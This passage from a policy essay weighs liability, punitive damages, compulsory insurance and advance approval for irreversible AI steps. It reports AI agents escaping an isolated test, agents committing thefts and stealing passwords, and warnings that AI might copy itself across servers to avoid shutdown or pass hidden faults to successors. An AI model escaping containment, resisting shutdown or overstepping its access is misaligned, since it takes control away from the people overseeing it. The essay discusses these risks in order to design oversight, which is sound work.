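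In a 2024 article in *Science*, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, which might copy themselves across the world's servers to avoid being shut down. The July break-in supports part of this concern, because agents escaped from an isolated test. But OpenAI could still shut them down, so the incident doesn't show an irreversible loss of control.

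The argument about successors is that an AI system with a hidden fault could pass it on to the models it trains, and that people might no longer understand the work well enough to notice. In 2024 Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and other scientists meeting in Beijing called for a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic and the falling number of human comments on new code make it more plausible that people will fall behind, but neither is evidence that a fault has become impossible to correct. A company that notices a fault can still delete the new model and return to an earlier version.

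| Activity | What people can undo | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model on isolated computers | Stop the test and delete the model | Nothing, if the isolation holds |
| Offering a model through company servers | Withdraw it | Harm that users have already done with it |
| Letting agents act on open networks | Stop the agents and replace stolen passwords | Leaks of private data; perhaps copies on other people's computers |
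| Letting AI develop its successor | Delete the successor, if people notice the fault in time | Possibly a lasting loss of control |
| Publishing weights | Remove the official download | Copies that others have made |

Most AI research falls under the first row. Researchers can abandon a small training run, a comparison of two datasets or a study of a model's internal workings without leaving anything dangerous behind.

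A research step should need approval in advance only if it can't be reversed and could cause severe harm. Nobody can unpublish a scientific paper or the weights of a weak model, but publishing them usually does little or no harm. The approval requirement may also need to cover information, since a published method for training dangerous models is as hard to recall as a published model.

### Auditing the steps before the dangerous one

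An irreversible act often follows months of reversible work. For example, a company trains a model, tests it and uses it internally before publishing the weights. An audit of the training or testing takes place after that stage but before the release.

When auditors select projects at random, many projects can reach their last step without this kind of audit. If auditors examine 5% of projects each month, a project that takes a year has about a 46% chance of an audit before its last step, and one that takes a month has a 5% chance. A regulator could instead require an audit of every listed project before the dangerous step, but if the company has to wait for the result, the requirement amounts to prior approval.

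Auditing early stages works best when the danger builds up slowly and leaves evidence, as with a large training run on thousands of chips. It works worst for quick decisions, such as an employee uploading weights or giving an agent internet access in an afternoon, because earlier records may contain no sign of the plan.

### Large damages after near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, wants to rely more on liability to reduce the risk of AI disasters. In his paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he accepts that nobody could pay compensation after the worst of them. In an essay in the magazine Noema, he adds that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse.

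His solution is to collect some of the money earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that the company can pay for, and the same conduct could have led to a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

If the firm with $1 billion caused a $10 billion accident, $9 billion of the harm would go unpaid, so at a 1% risk the firm escapes $90 million in expected damages. If the same carelessness leads to a small accident in 20% of cases, a court could recover that sum by awarding $450 million each time. If small accidents happen in only 5% of cases, the award would have to be $1.8 billion, which the firm couldn't pay. But a smaller award can still deter. With a 5% chance of a small accident, any award above $200 million would have an expected cost greater than the $10 million the firm expected to gain by skipping the isolation.

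Near misses therefore have to be much more common than catastrophes and have the same causes. In an online discussion, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that companies might eliminate the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk, for example by blocking an agent's clumsy thefts without changing the tendency that causes them. His answer is to make punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated, so that companies gain most from precautions that reduce both. That makes sense in principle, but a court would need an estimate of the correlation for a disaster that has never happened.

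US courts might also reject such large awards. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. An award of $450 million after a $2 million accident would be 225 times the compensation. To uphold it, judges would have to accept that the catastrophe the company risked should count as well.

### Compulsory insurance

A government could also require developers to buy insurance against the harm they might cause. For the $10 billion accident, a fair premium would be about $100 million. The firm would then isolate the experiment, because skipping the isolation saves only $20 million. Weil supports this too. A Harvard College (2026) notice for one of his talks describes a framework that combines strict liability, punitive damages and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

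Shavell found that compulsory insurance works well if insurers can see how careful a firm is and charge accordingly. If they can't, it may make things worse. He imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for its nuclear plant. Without insurance, it could lose everything in an accident, so it might train its operators well. With full insurance, it may skimp on training that the insurer can't observe. Similarly, an insurer covering AI risks could check fairly easily whether a monitor is switched on, but not whether staff understand its alerts.

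The insurer also has to estimate a new risk without a history of claims. If it wrongly judges the chance of the $10 billion accident to be 0.1%, it will charge about $10 million, and the firm will go ahead. And no policy helps if the losses bankrupt the insurer.

An insurer that must price an experiment before the work starts is, in effect, reviewing it in advance. The insurer has a better incentive than an ethics board, because it loses money if it approves dangerous work and loses customers if it refuses safe work. But like a developer, it may neglect any harm larger than it could pay for.

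Shavell discusses other remedies. A law could require developers to have a minimum amount of assets before starting dangerous work, but that would exclude small firms that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. Courts could make parent companies pay for harm their subsidiaries cause. Criminal penalties could deter managers who would risk a company's money but not their own freedom.

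### Using liability and regulation together

Combining advance approval with later audits is often better than relying on either alone. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argue that when firms are uncertain how liability will work in practice, negligence lawsuits alone lead them to take the wrong amount of care, and that a safety rule imposed beforehand can correct this. The rule should demand less than it would without lawsuits, because the threat of a lawsuit will encourage some firms to do more. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on that paper, found that the argument needed a further assumption.

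Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. A regulator doesn't know enough to set the right rule for every firm, and liability fails where firms can't pay or may escape a lawsuit, so each can make up for some of the other's weakness.

In the earlier example, liability removes $10 million of the $20 million saving. If the fine for skipping the isolation were $50 million, auditors would need about a 20% chance of detection to remove the rest, compared with 40% without liability. Combining audits with liability still fails if approval protects a company from lawsuits. Sarel warns that companies will do only the minimum if complying with a rule exempts them from liability.

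Legal scholars disagree about whether lawsuits or regulation should come first. In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung gave lawsuits a secondary role and preferred regulation if governments had to choose. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the core problem, that developers impose risks on people outside the company. His view is more persuasive for harms that a company can pay for. In a later article, Ramakrishnan calls for government institutions or neutral experts with the power to make developers investigate and reduce risks.

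Reviewers with any such power could require sensible precautions without predicting the exact accident. Precautions that prevented only one in four accidents of the kind in the example would still avert $25 million of expected harm each time. A common objection is that reviewers can't foresee new kinds of harm either. Biologists overestimated the danger of *E. coli* K-12, and a committee could hardly have predicted the attack on Hugging Face. This objection is stronger against experts who claim to know a project is safe, because their approval may make everyone else less watchful.

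### Approval for a short list and audits for the rest

A mixed system would require permission for a few activities and let researchers start everything else immediately, subject to audits. The rules for genetic engineering and pathogen research already use versions of this design. For AI, the activities requiring permission might include publishing the weights of models that have shown dangerous abilities, running agents without safeguards where they could reach outside networks, and letting AI systems train successors without a person checking each stage.

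Some of these activities are easier to recognise than others. A company can easily establish whether outsiders will be able to download a model's weights. It has to use judgement to decide whether people are still properly checking the development of the model's successor, and a company in a hurry will tend to judge in its own favour.

Any boundary gives companies a reason to classify their work on the easier side. Suppose waiting for approval would cost a developer $20 million, and developers have classified 1,000 projects as unlisted, 50 of which look close to the boundary. Auditors can examine 100 of the 1,000 projects, and they recognise 80% of the misclassified ones they examine.

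| How auditors choose | Penalty needed to deter near the boundary | Penalty needed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 100 projects at random | Over $250 million | Over $250 million |
| All 50 near the boundary, plus 50 others at random | Over $25 million | Over $475 million |

If auditors concentrate on doubtful cases, a modest penalty is enough to deter violations near the boundary without more audits. But this also rewards developers who describe a dangerous project as obviously harmless. Auditors should therefore sort projects partly by evidence that developers can't easily disguise, such as how much computing power a project uses and which networks its agents can reach. They also need to watch for companies that split one listed project into several unlisted ones.

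Faster approval also reduces the temptation. If the wait cost $2 million instead of $20 million, every penalty in the table would fall by nine-tenths. Cutting the cost of the wait that much may be easier than finding ten times as many auditors. For doubtful projects, the regulator could use the one-week wait that the National Research Council committee proposed for excused studies, during which reviewers could call a project in for review. The regulator could also give developers a quick, binding answer about whether a project needs advance approval.

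Deterrence can fail, so where possible, someone other than the developer should check for permission right before the irreversible step. For example, websites that host AI models could ask for an approval number before accepting weights, although a determined developer could share the files directly.

The list would also need regular pruning, because reviewers who fear blame will tend to add activities and rarely remove any. Evidence of safety could justify looser rules, as it did for *E. coli* K-12. AI developers could earn exemptions by showing, in tests that outsiders can repeat, that their agents stay contained and that people can still shut them down.
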